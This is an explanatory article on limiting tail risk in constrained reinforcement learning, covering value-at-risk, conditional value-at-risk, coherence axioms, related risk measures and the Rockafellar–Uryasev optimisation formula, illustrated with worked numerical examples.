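# Constraining tail risk in reinforcement learning: conditional value-at-risk and other coherent risk measures

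## What it means to limit the tail of a cost distribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Designers often also want to keep something else low, such as collisions, overheating or lost money. They can give the agent a second signal, a cost, and limit it during training. The limit usually applies to the average cost over many runs. That average can be acceptable even when a few runs go very badly, so some researchers instead limit the cost of the worst few per cent of runs. The best-known measure for this is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that gives the average cost of those worst runs.

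### Decision processes with a separate cost

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. At every time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode.

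A constrained Markov decision process, which most papers trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds a cost c(s, a) that is separate from the reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up both signals over an episode. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, the two totals are

$$R=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),\qquad C=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t).$$

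C is the cumulative cost, and the choice of whether to discount it matters for safety. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) discounts costs in problems from finance and marketing, but sets the discount factor γ to 1 for engineering safety, because there "future threats are often as important as the current one".

The same policy can produce a cheap episode today and an expensive one tomorrow, since chance plays a part in the environment and often in the policy too. C is therefore a random variable, and a limit on it first has to reduce its whole distribution to one number. The common choice is the mean. An expected-cost constraint asks for the policy with the highest mean reward among those whose mean cumulative cost stays within a limit β:

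$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C]\le\beta.$$

If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training under such limits, counts a policy as safe only if it meets all of them.

A limit on the mean cost gives only a weak guarantee. In a chemical process example from the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), the cost is high whenever the next state is above a maximum temperature, and low or zero otherwise. Limiting the mean then gives "only statistical safety guarantees", because the process may overheat in any one episode as long as the average cost over many episodes stays low. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts this with a hard constraint, which is stricter and requires safety at every step, and a chance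 constraint, which limits the probability that the system ever leaves its safe region.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

One can replace the mean cost in the constraint with a risk measure such as CVaR and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes risk-constrained versions this way.

Such measures need a confidence level α, which fixes the tail fraction ε = 1 − α. At α = 0.95 the tail is the worst 5% of episodes. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which introduced the term, lists 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as commonly used levels.

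Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the cumulative cost stays at or below with probability at least α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min\{z:\ \mathbb{P}(C\le z)\ge\alpha\}.$$

VaR is at most β exactly when the cost exceeds β with probability at most ε. A VaR limit is therefore the same condition as a chance constraint on the cumulative cost, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. This condition does not limit how far the cost can exceed β.

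CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that it is identical to expected shortfall, a tail average common in banking. If the cost distribution is smooth, CVaR is the mean cost given that the cost is at or above VaR, which is how Prashanth (2014) defines it in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*.

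That shortcut can fail when a lump of probability sits exactly at VaR. Lumps are ordinary in reinforcement learning. If the cost counts collisions, for instance, every episode without a collision costs exactly 0. The general definition, which Sarykalin and colleagues set out, is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=w\,\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C)+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[C\mid C>\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C)],\qquad w=\frac{\mathbb{P}(C\le\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C))-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

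The tail consists of the worst outcomes, counted from the worst down until their probabilities add up to ε. If the last outcome has more probability than is needed to reach ε, only the needed part counts. (If VaR is the largest possible cost, CVaR equals VaR.) Sarykalin and colleagues illustrate this with six equally likely losses. At α = 2/3, the tail holds the two largest losses, and CVaR is their average. At α = 7/12, the tail holds two and a half losses, so the two largest get a weight of 2/5 each and the third largest gets 1/5.

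Notation in this literature is inconsistent and easy to misread. Acerbi and Tasche write α for the tail fraction and measure profits, so bad outcomes are low numbers. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level and α for a threshold on the loss. Chow and colleagues use α for the confidence level but refer to the "worst-case α-fraction of losses" where their formula averages over the worst 1 − α fraction. From here on, α is the confidence level, ε is the tail fraction and β is the cost limit.

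### Two policies with the same mean

Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 with probability 0.96 and 250 with probability 0.04. Both have a mean cost of 10.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| VaR at α = 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.90 | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR at α = 0.95 | 10 | 200 |
| VaR at α = 0.99 | 10 | 250 |
| CVaR at α = 0.99 | 10 | 250 |

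At α = 0.95, policy B's VaR is 0, because the cost is 0 in 96% of episodes. Its 5% tail consists of the 4% of episodes that cost 250 and another 1% that cost 0. The weight w is (0.96 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.2, so CVaR is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 250 = 200. Both shortcut formulas give the wrong CVaR. The mean cost of episodes at or above VaR is 10, since every episode costs at least 0, and the mean cost of episodes strictly above VaR is 250.

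The two policies have the same mean cost, so no limit on the mean can separate them. A VaR limit of 5 at the 0.95 level rules out A, whose cost never exceeds 10, and allows B. A CVaR limit of 50 at the same level does the reverse.

An expected-cost limit restrains the tail a little. If costs are never negative, the worst fraction ε of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so CVaR is at most the mean divided by ε. With a mean of 10 and ε = 0.05, the ceiling is 200, and policy B reaches it. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 50 through the mean alone, the designer would have to lower the limit to 2.5, which would also exclude policy A.

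CVaR is still an average, though, so it hides differences inside the tail. A third policy that costs 10,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise also has a mean of 10, a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 200 at the 0.95 level. It differs from B at a higher confidence level. At α = 0.999, its CVaR is 10,000 and B's is 250. The choice of α is therefore part of the safety requirement. Unlike VaR, CVaR is also coherent, meaning it meets four consistency conditions for risk measures.

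### Learning under a limit

An agent usually learns a policy with adjustable parameters θ, for example the weights of a neural network. To improve it, the training algorithm needs the policy gradient, an estimate of how a small change in θ would change the objective. The difficulty is that θ does not change what a given episode costs. It changes how probable the episode is. The score-function method, also known as the likelihood-ratio method, deals with this:

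$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[C]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,C\,\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The sum on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes that episode's actions more probable. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, multiplies each direction by the episode's cost, and averages the results. It then steps against this average to make high-cost episodes less frequent. To make high-reward episodes more frequent, it replaces C with R and steps along the average instead.

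The formula contains no model of the environment. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the derivative because they do not depend on θ. As Prashanth notes, simulated episodes are therefore enough to estimate the gradient. When the objective is a mean, one can also subtract any constant from C without biasing the estimate, because the directions average to zero. A well-chosen constant makes the estimate less noisy.

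The limit itself enters through a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on breaking the constraint. Write ρ(C) for whichever number is under the limit, the mean or CVaR. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\big(\rho(C)-\beta\big)\Big).$$

Training adjusts the policy parameters to increase the bracketed expression and adjusts λ to decrease it. When ρ(C) is above β, λ rises and cost weighs more heavily in the next policy update. When ρ(C) is below β, λ falls, but never below zero. For example, with a CVaR limit of 50 and a step size of 0.01 for λ, each update adds 1.5 to λ while the agent follows policy B, which has a CVaR of 200. Under policy A, which has a CVaR of 10, each update subtracts 0.4. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this relaxation as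 the typical way to solve the expected-cost problem.

Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, turn the method into a template for any risk measure. In principle the policy should settle before each change in λ, but in practice both updates run side by side, with smaller steps for λ so that the policy has nearly adapted to one value before the next. The bracketed expression is generally not a convex function of θ, so the procedure is only guaranteed to find a local solution, one that no small change of θ or λ improves. During training, standard multiplier updates may also overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, according to *CSPO*.

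The template requires estimates of ρ(C) and its gradient. Both come directly from the sampled episodes when ρ is the mean. They take more work to estimate when ρ is CVaR, because only the tail is informative and its position shifts as the policy changes.

### CVaR as an objective and as a constraint

CVaR can also replace the mean in the objective. The agent then looks for the policy with the best average over its worst outcomes, and there is no limit β. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) take this approach in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) continues that line of work. Under a constraint, by contrast, the agent maximises mean reward among the policies that satisfy the limit.

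Minimising CVaR and constraining it can lead to different policies. Suppose policy A earns a mean reward of 50 and policy B earns 80, but A has the lower CVaR of cost at the 0.95 level. An agent that minimises this CVaR picks A whatever the rewards are. An agent that maximises mean reward subject to a CVaR limit picks A if the limit is 50 and B if it is 200. The constrained agent gains nothing by reducing tail cost further once it meets the limit. An objective made of CVaR alone does not depend on what happens in the other 95% of episodes.

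A constraint thus depends heavily on the choice of β. Prashanth and Fu see this as an advantage, since a limit often has a practical meaning that an abstract risk-aversion parameter lacks. Their example is a traffic controller required to keep delays under an hour with 99% probability. The drawback is that a limit may be impossible to meet, and Chow and colleagues have to assume that at least one policy satisfies theirs with room to spare. The algorithms for optimising CVaR and for constraining it are similar. Tamar and colleagues remark that their gradient estimator for CVaR is the key component in both, and that a standard penalty method extends it to handle a constraint.

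### From portfolios to learned policies

Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote for investors, and in their September 1999 paper they tested their method on a portfolio of large-company stocks, government bonds and small-company stocks. The paper's main contribution is a formula that makes CVaR easy to minimise. They first assumed smooth loss distributions, then covered distributions in which a single loss value can have positive probability in a sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Others then combined CVaR with expected loss in various ways, including minimising expected loss under a CVaR limit.

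According to *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), Boda and Filar, and later Bäuerle and Ott, extended the idea to Markov decision processes with known transition probabilities. Boda and Filar used dynamic programming, which limited them to small problems.

A policy in reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of the episodes, whereas an investor's choice of portfolio generally does not affect asset prices. Tamar and colleagues made this point in April 2014, derived a CVaR gradient that accounts for the policy's effect and used it to train a controller for Tetris. A month later Prashanth applied their formula to a constrained problem, minimising the average of one cost while limiting the CVaR of another. Chow and Ghavamzadeh followed that summer with a version that minimises the mean of a single cost and limits its CVaR. Their longer 2015 paper with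 colleagues gave the constraint its own cost and added algorithms for chance constraints. Chow and colleagues observed that risk-constrained formulations had until then "largely gone unaddressed", with only a few exceptions such as Borkar and Jain's work on CVaR limits for tasks of fixed length.

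## Coherence axioms and the case against value-at-risk

VaR and CVaR are two of the many risk measures that a designer could constrain. To narrow the choice, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. They wrote about finance, where such a measure typically sets the capital that a firm must hold against possible losses.

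### The four axioms

Let X and Y be two random costs that depend on the same chance outcomes, and let ρ be a risk measure. For costs, where high numbers are bad, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if $X\le Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$. If one policy never costs more than another, no limit can reject the cheaper policy and accept the dearer one.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$ for any fixed number c. A certain cost of 5 in every episode uses up exactly 5 of the limit.
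- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(kX)=k\,\rho(X)$ for any $k\ge 0$. A designer who switches from minutes of delay to seconds multiplies both the cost and the limit by 60, and the same policies pass.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$. If one source of cost stays within a limit of 30 and another within a limit of 20, their total stays within 50, however the two are related.

VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Suppose a machine has two independent faults, and each costs 100 with probability 0.04 in any episode. Each fault alone costs 0 in 96% of episodes, so its VaR at α = 0.95 is 0. But the probability of at least one fault is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the total cost is 100.

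| Measure at α = 0.95 | Each fault alone | Sum of the two | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

The worst 5% of episodes by total cost are the 0.16% with both faults and another 4.84% with only one. The CVaR of the total cost is therefore (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, well below 160.

The failure can be much worse than this. If there are 25 faults, each with probability 0.04, and exactly one occurs in every episode, then each fault has a VaR of 0 but every episode has a cost of 100. A designer who checked each fault separately against a VaR limit would approve them all. Heath made this objection for firms, which cannot divide a VaR limit among their activities, in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, the abstract of a talk with the same title as the article.

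Heath also objected that VaR can discourage diversification. Suppose an agent can send all its traffic over one unreliable link or half over each of two, and each link fails independently with probability 0.04. A failure causes a loss of 100 if the link carries all the traffic and 50 if it carries half. At the 95% level, VaR is 0 for the single link and 50 for the split, so it favors the single link. CVaR favors the split, at 51.6 compared with 80 for the single link.

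If costs are jointly normal, VaR equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which makes it convex for any α of at least 0.5, according to *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015). VaR can fail to be convex when costs are skewed, as with rare faults, which are the usual reason for a tail limit.

A separate weakness of VaR is that it ignores the size of the worst costs. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example in which a robot that minimises VaR at α = 0.7 accepts a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion rather than a 20% chance of a cost of 3, because this choice lowers its VaR from 2 to 1.99. Coherence alone does not make a measure sensitive to tail risk. The mean is coherent, but it could not distinguish the steady policy A from policy B, which has a 4% chance of a cost of 250.

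### CVaR as a worst-case expectation

CVaR is subadditive because one can write it as the worst of a set of expected costs. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes ω with probabilities p(ω). Imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution q to make the expected cost as high as possible, but who may not multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 1/ε. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon}\ \sum_\omega q(\omega)\,C(\omega),\qquad \mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon=\Big\{q:\ 0\le q(\omega)\le\frac{p(\omega)}{\varepsilon},\ \sum_\omega q(\omega)=1\Big\}.$$

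The adversary maximizes the expected cost by raising the probability of the highest-cost outcome to its cap, then doing the same for the next highest, until the new probabilities add up to 1. The chosen outcomes then make up exactly the worst fraction ε of the original distribution, and their probabilities have all grown by the same factor, so the new expected cost is CVaR.

Subadditivity now takes one line. For every q in the set,

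$$\mathbb{E}_q[X+Y]=\mathbb{E}_q[X]+\mathbb{E}_q[Y]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y),$$

and this holds in particular for the q that is worst for X + Y. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, start from finitely many outcomes in much this way and extend the result to every random cost with a finite mean.

In the two-fault example, the adversary can raise any probability by at most a factor of 20. For one fault alone, it raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.8, which gives an expected cost of 80. For the total, it must choose a single distribution for both faults, and it cannot give each a probability of 0.8. It raises the probability of a double fault from 0.0016 to 0.032 and assigns the remaining 0.968 to episodes with exactly one fault. The expected cost is 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2.

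The proof applies only to the full definition of CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche showed that the plain average of losses beyond VaR can fail to be coherent when the distribution has jumps. The two faults are an example, because the mean cost at or above VaR is 4 for each fault alone and about 102 for the total.

Every coherent measure has a representation of this kind, called its dual representation. The set of distributions the adversary can choose from is the measure's risk envelope. The envelope contains only p for the mean, and every distribution on the same outcomes for the worst possible cost. CVaR's envelope grows from the first of these to the second as ε falls from 1 towards 0.

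The envelope also connects CVaR to model error. If a policy meets a CVaR limit of β at α = 0.95 in a simulator, its mean cost in reality is at most β, provided that no outcome is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the simulator. This bound does not cover accidents the simulator never produces, because any nonzero probability is more than 20 times zero.

### Spectral measures and other relatives

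A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the cost quantiles whose weights never fall as the outcomes get worse. CVaR meets this condition because it gives equal weight to all quantiles beyond α and none to the rest. VaR violates it because it puts all its weight on one quantile, so the weights fall to zero for worse outcomes. *On Quantile Risk Measures and Their Domain* (2017) proves that a measure built from quantiles is subadditive if and only if its distortion function, whose slope gives the weights, is convex. CVaR is therefore subadditive and VaR is not.

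Majumdar and Pavone derive the same family by adding two axioms to the original four. Law invariance means that ρ depends only on the distribution of the cost. Comonotone additivity means that ρ(X + Y) equals ρ(X) + ρ(Y) when the two costs always rise and fall together, since combining such costs provides no diversification. The measures that meet all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different confidence levels, which range from the mean at level 0 to the worst case at level 1. A designer could limit half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.95, which for policy B is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200 = 105.

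Some coherent measures are not spectral. Mean-semideviation adds a penalty for costs above the mean:

$$\rho(C)=\mathbb{E}[C]+\kappa\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\mathbb{E}[C],0)^2\big]},\qquad 0\le\kappa\le 1.$$

It satisfies the four original axioms and law invariance but not comonotone additivity. Counting only deviations above the mean is essential for monotonicity, which the popular mean-variance measure breaks by also penalising costs below the mean. Majumdar and Pavone compare costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely, with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same outcomes. The first set's cost is never higher in any outcome, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second.

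The entropic risk measure, common in control theory, gives extra weight to high costs through an exponential:

$$\rho_\gamma(C)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big],\qquad \gamma>0.$$

The entropic risk measure tends to the mean as γ approaches 0 and to the worst case as γ grows. It is monotone, translation invariant and convex, but neither positively homogeneous nor subadditive. At γ = 0.01, its value for policy B is 37, and doubling every cost raises it to 193, more than five times as much. In its dual representation, the adversary may choose any distribution on the same outcomes, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from p, which Föllmer and Weber express as relative entropy.

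Entropic VaR turns that penalty into a fixed budget. It is the highest expected cost over all distributions whose relative entropy from p is at most log(1/ε), or equivalently

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{\gamma>0}\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Entropic VaR is coherent because it is the highest expected cost over a fixed set of distributions. That set contains every distribution in CVaR's envelope, so entropic VaR is never below CVaR at the same level.

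| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Value for policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 200 |
| Half mean, half CVaR (spectral) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 105 |
| Mean-semideviation, κ = 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 58 |
| Entropic VaR, α = 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 243 |
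| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | yes | yes | no | no | 37 |
| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | 2,410 |

(Majumdar and Pavone list mean-variance as failing translation invariance too, but a fixed extra cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance alone.)

The coherent measures in the table range from 58 to 243 for the same policy. The axioms exclude some measures, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give the tail.

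### How an optimiser responds to a VaR limit

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, criticised VaR on different grounds. They worked out how an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth behaves under a VaR limit. The investor trades continuously and can buy protection against any event. The limit is that the probability of final wealth falling below a fixed floor must be at most ε.

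The best strategy divides market states into three groups. In good states, the investor behaves much as they would without a limit. In intermediate states, the investor buys just enough protection to finish at the floor. In the worst states, whose total probability is exactly ε, the investor buys no protection, because it is most expensive there and the limit does not depend on the size of the loss. The investor pays for the intermediate protection by giving up wealth in the other two groups, and so ends up poorer in the worst states than an investor with no limit.

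In Basak and Shapiro's numerical cases, losses in the worst states are only 1% to 10% larger under the VaR limit than with no limit. They also propose an alternative, which limits the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. Under that limit, the investor partly insures the worst states and loses less there than with no limit. Losses in those states are often two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the alternative. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, ε = 5% and an expected-loss limit of 1% of initial wealth, they are almost twice as large.

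This alternative measures losses from a fixed floor and, unlike CVaR, is not translation invariant. Basak and Shapiro remark that monotonicity is the only critical axiom in their setting, so their case against VaR does not rest on subadditivity. The strength of their case depends on how prices move. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou found that the possibility of sudden price jumps leads the investor to insure more fully and eases the problem.

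A reinforcement learning agent has the same incentive whenever it can trade moderate costs for extreme ones. It can meet a VaR limit by concentrating its costs in the worst 5% of episodes, where the limit doesn't restrict their size.

CVaR prevents that exploit, but an optimiser may find another. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, consider a trader with limited liability, who keeps the gains but does not bear the losses. Suppose the market offers a position that costs nothing to enter, has a CVaR of at most 0 and sometimes pays off. By positive homogeneity, a million units of it also have a CVaR of at most 0. By subadditivity, adding them to a portfolio never raises the portfolio's CVaR. The trader can therefore increase the expected gain without bound, while the rare losses grow in proportion.

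Whether such positions exist depends on the market. With normally distributed returns and ε = 1%, they would require an unrealistically high reward for risk. In the Black–Scholes model, a standard model for pricing options, they exist at every confidence level. For options on the S&P 500 share index, Armstrong and Brigo found that the answer depended on the probability model they fitted to the data. They blame positive homogeneity, and show that suitable limits on expected utility, which penalise large losses more than proportionally, do restrain the trader. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) describes a drastic difference between a one-off limit and one that applies throughout trading.

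The loophole exists only if gains can cancel losses inside the constrained quantity. If an agent's cost can never be negative, a CVaR of 0 means that the cost is always 0, so there is nothing dangerous to scale up. A cost signal that subtracts benefits from harms could reopen the loophole.

### Costs that are not money

The axioms are easiest to defend when costs are monetary, and Majumdar and Pavone explicitly start from that case for robots. They imagine a certification agency that requires a deposit of ρ(C) before a robot may operate, to cover any damage. Adding a known fee then raises the deposit by the amount of the fee, changing the currency rescales it, and two robots together should need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

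They doubt that subadditivity suits every task. Their example is a humanoid robot with one cost for leaning away from the vertical and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks would mean. They suggest that subadditivity and comonotone additivity matter for high-level decisions, where a system can spread its risks, but may be irrelevant to low-level control.

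Subadditivity also applies only to costs that add up. If losing one of two brakes has a cost of 1 and losing both has a cost of 1,000, the cost of losing both is not the sum of the individual costs. The designer has to include that interaction in the cost function, because no axiom for ρ specifies it.

Majumdar and Pavone think positive homogeneity should hold in any robotics application, since scaling a cost merely changes its units. Föllmer and Weber find the axiom questionable even in finance, because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable. Converting minutes to seconds changes nothing in the world, but an accident that injures a hundred people instead of ten may do more than ten times the harm, for instance because the local hospital runs out of beds. CVaR of the number of injured would rise only tenfold. Föllmer and Weber therefore concentrate on convex risk measures,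 a wider class that includes the entropic measure. These must satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity, but not positive homogeneity. A designer can instead keep CVaR and make the cost function steeper, though Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping costs to express an attitude to risk can turn into "cost function hacking".

The axioms also don't address choosing at random between policies, which matters for learned policies. Suppose one policy always costs 50, and another costs 100 with probability 0.025 and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.95. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them has a CVaR of 62.5, because the worst 5% of its episodes all cost either 50 or 100. Mixing two policies that each meet a CVaR limit of 50 can therefore break the limit. This cannot happen with VaR, because if each policy's cost exceeds β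 with probability at most ε, so does the cost of any mixture. According to Föllmer and Weber, expectiles, a family of asymmetrically weighted averages, are the only coherent measures based on the distribution alone for which a mixture of two equally risky policies has the same risk as each policy.

### When failure is all-or-nothing

VaR is the natural choice when all failures are equally severe. Let the cost be 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of failure. The mean cost is p, CVaR is the smaller of p/ε and 1, and VaR is 0 if p is at most ε and 1 otherwise. All three depend only on p. A requirement of at most 1% failures is a chance constraint, or equivalently a VaR of 0 at α = 0.99. Expressed through CVaR at α = 0.95, it becomes a limit of 0.2, which is harder to explain and adds no protection. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no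 events such as collisions with obstacles, but reject them where the cost can take a range of values.

The subadditivity objection is also weaker here. If either of the two faults in the earlier example destroys the machine, the probability of losing it is 7.84%, so a VaR above 0 is an appropriate warning. The designer can still give each fault its own limit by dividing the tail fraction between them. If each fault has a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of at least one fault is at most 5%, whether or not the faults are independent.

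A VaR limit also doesn't require the designer to quantify how bad a disaster would be. If the designer raises the assumed cost of a fatal accident from 100 to 10,000, the accident's contribution to CVaR grows a hundredfold, while a limit on its probability stays the same. VaR is also less sensitive to the shape of the extreme tail, which makes it easier to check against data. But most physical failures vary in severity. A cost function that treats a collision at walking pace the same as one at motorway speed gives the agent no incentive to prefer the slower one.

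## The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR as a tail average is awkward to optimise. It refers to VaR, so after every change of policy one would have to find VaR again before averaging the costs beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed that step by writing CVaR as the minimum of a simple function of one number, the threshold variable ν:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}F(\nu),\qquad F(\nu)=\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big].$$

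The overrun, max(C − ν, 0), is the part of an episode's cost above ν. At ν = 100, an episode with cost 250 has an overrun of 150, and an episode with cost 80 has none. F is ν plus 1/ε times the average overrun. At α = 0.95, the multiplier 1/ε is 20. Raising ν increases the first term and shrinks the second, and the best ν minimizes their sum.

### Why the minimum equals CVaR

Suppose ν rises by a small amount. The first term of F rises by the same amount. The overrun falls by that amount in every episode that costs more than ν and stays at zero in the rest, so the average overrun falls in proportion to the probability of exceeding ν. The slope of F is therefore

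$$F'(\nu)=1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(C>\nu)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a smooth cost distribution, the slope of F is zero exactly when the probability of exceeding ν equals ε, which happens at VaR. The slope never decreases as ν grows, because raising ν cannot make exceeding it more likely. F is therefore convex, and any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum.

If the distribution has lumps, the slope can jump past zero without ever equalling it. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* handles this case with separate slopes to the right and left of ν:

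$$F'_{+}(\nu)=1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(C>\nu)}{\varepsilon},\qquad F'_{-}(\nu)=1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(C\ge\nu)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Every number from the left slope to the right slope is a subgradient of F at ν. F is minimized at ν exactly when zero is one of them, which means P(C > ν) ≤ ε ≤ P(C ≥ ν). VaR is the smallest such ν.

It remains to check the value of F there. Setting ν = VaR and splitting the average overrun into a probability and a conditional mean gives

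$$F(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\frac{\mathbb{P}(C>\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid C>\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha]-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big).$$

The fraction in front of the bracket is 1 − w, where w is the weight on VaR in the general definition of CVaR. The right-hand side therefore equals w times VaR plus 1 − w times the mean cost beyond VaR, as in the definition. The 2002 paper notes that there is no formula of this kind for either of the two shortcut averages, the mean of costs at or above VaR and the mean of costs strictly above it.

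Policy B, which costs 250 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise, gives these values at α = 0.95:

| ν | Average overrun | F(ν) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 390 |
| 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 6 | 220 |
| 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 |

For policy B, the slope is −19 when ν is below 0, 0.2 between 0 and 250, and 1 above 250. No threshold has exactly 5% of episodes above it, but the slope changes from negative to positive at ν = 0, so the minimum is there. This minimizer is policy B's VaR, and the minimum value, 200, is its CVaR.

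More than one ν can minimise F. At α = 0.96, F equals its minimum of 250 for every ν from 0 to 250, and VaR is the lower end of that interval. If α rises from 0.959 to 0.961, VaR jumps from 0 to 250, while CVaR moves only from about 244 to 250. The 2002 paper attributes the better behaviour of CVaR to the fact that the minimum value of a function usually changes more smoothly than the point where it occurs.

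### Putting the formula inside a constraint

A designer who wants CVaR to be at most β can use F without finding its minimum first. The requirement is equivalent to the existence of some ν with F(ν) ≤ β, and the argument takes two steps:

1. Suppose CVaR is at most β. Choose ν = VaR. Then F(ν) equals CVaR, so F(ν) ≤ β.
2. Suppose some ν has F(ν) ≤ β. CVaR is the minimum of F, so it cannot exceed F(ν), and it is at most β too.

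The constrained problem therefore becomes a search over the policy parameters θ and ν together:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\le\beta.$$

This equivalence does not require convexity. The 2002 paper proves it for any objective and any set of decisions, so Chow and Ghavamzadeh could apply it to Markov decision processes. It depends on CVaR being a minimum over ν, because the CVaR constraint then holds if a single value of ν satisfies the inequality. If CVaR were a maximum, the inequality would have to hold for every ν.

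The ν that satisfies the constraint need not be VaR. With a limit of 230, policy B satisfies the constraint at any ν from about −1.6 to 150. CVaR can also be below the limit when the inequality in ν holds with equality, although the 2002 paper states that the two are then equal. For example, with a limit of 220 and ν = 100, policy B gives F(ν) = 220, but its CVaR is 200. With a positive Lagrange multiplier λ, minimising the penalty λ(F(ν) − β) over ν removes this gap between F(ν) and CVaR, because it also minimises F, whose minimum is CVaR.

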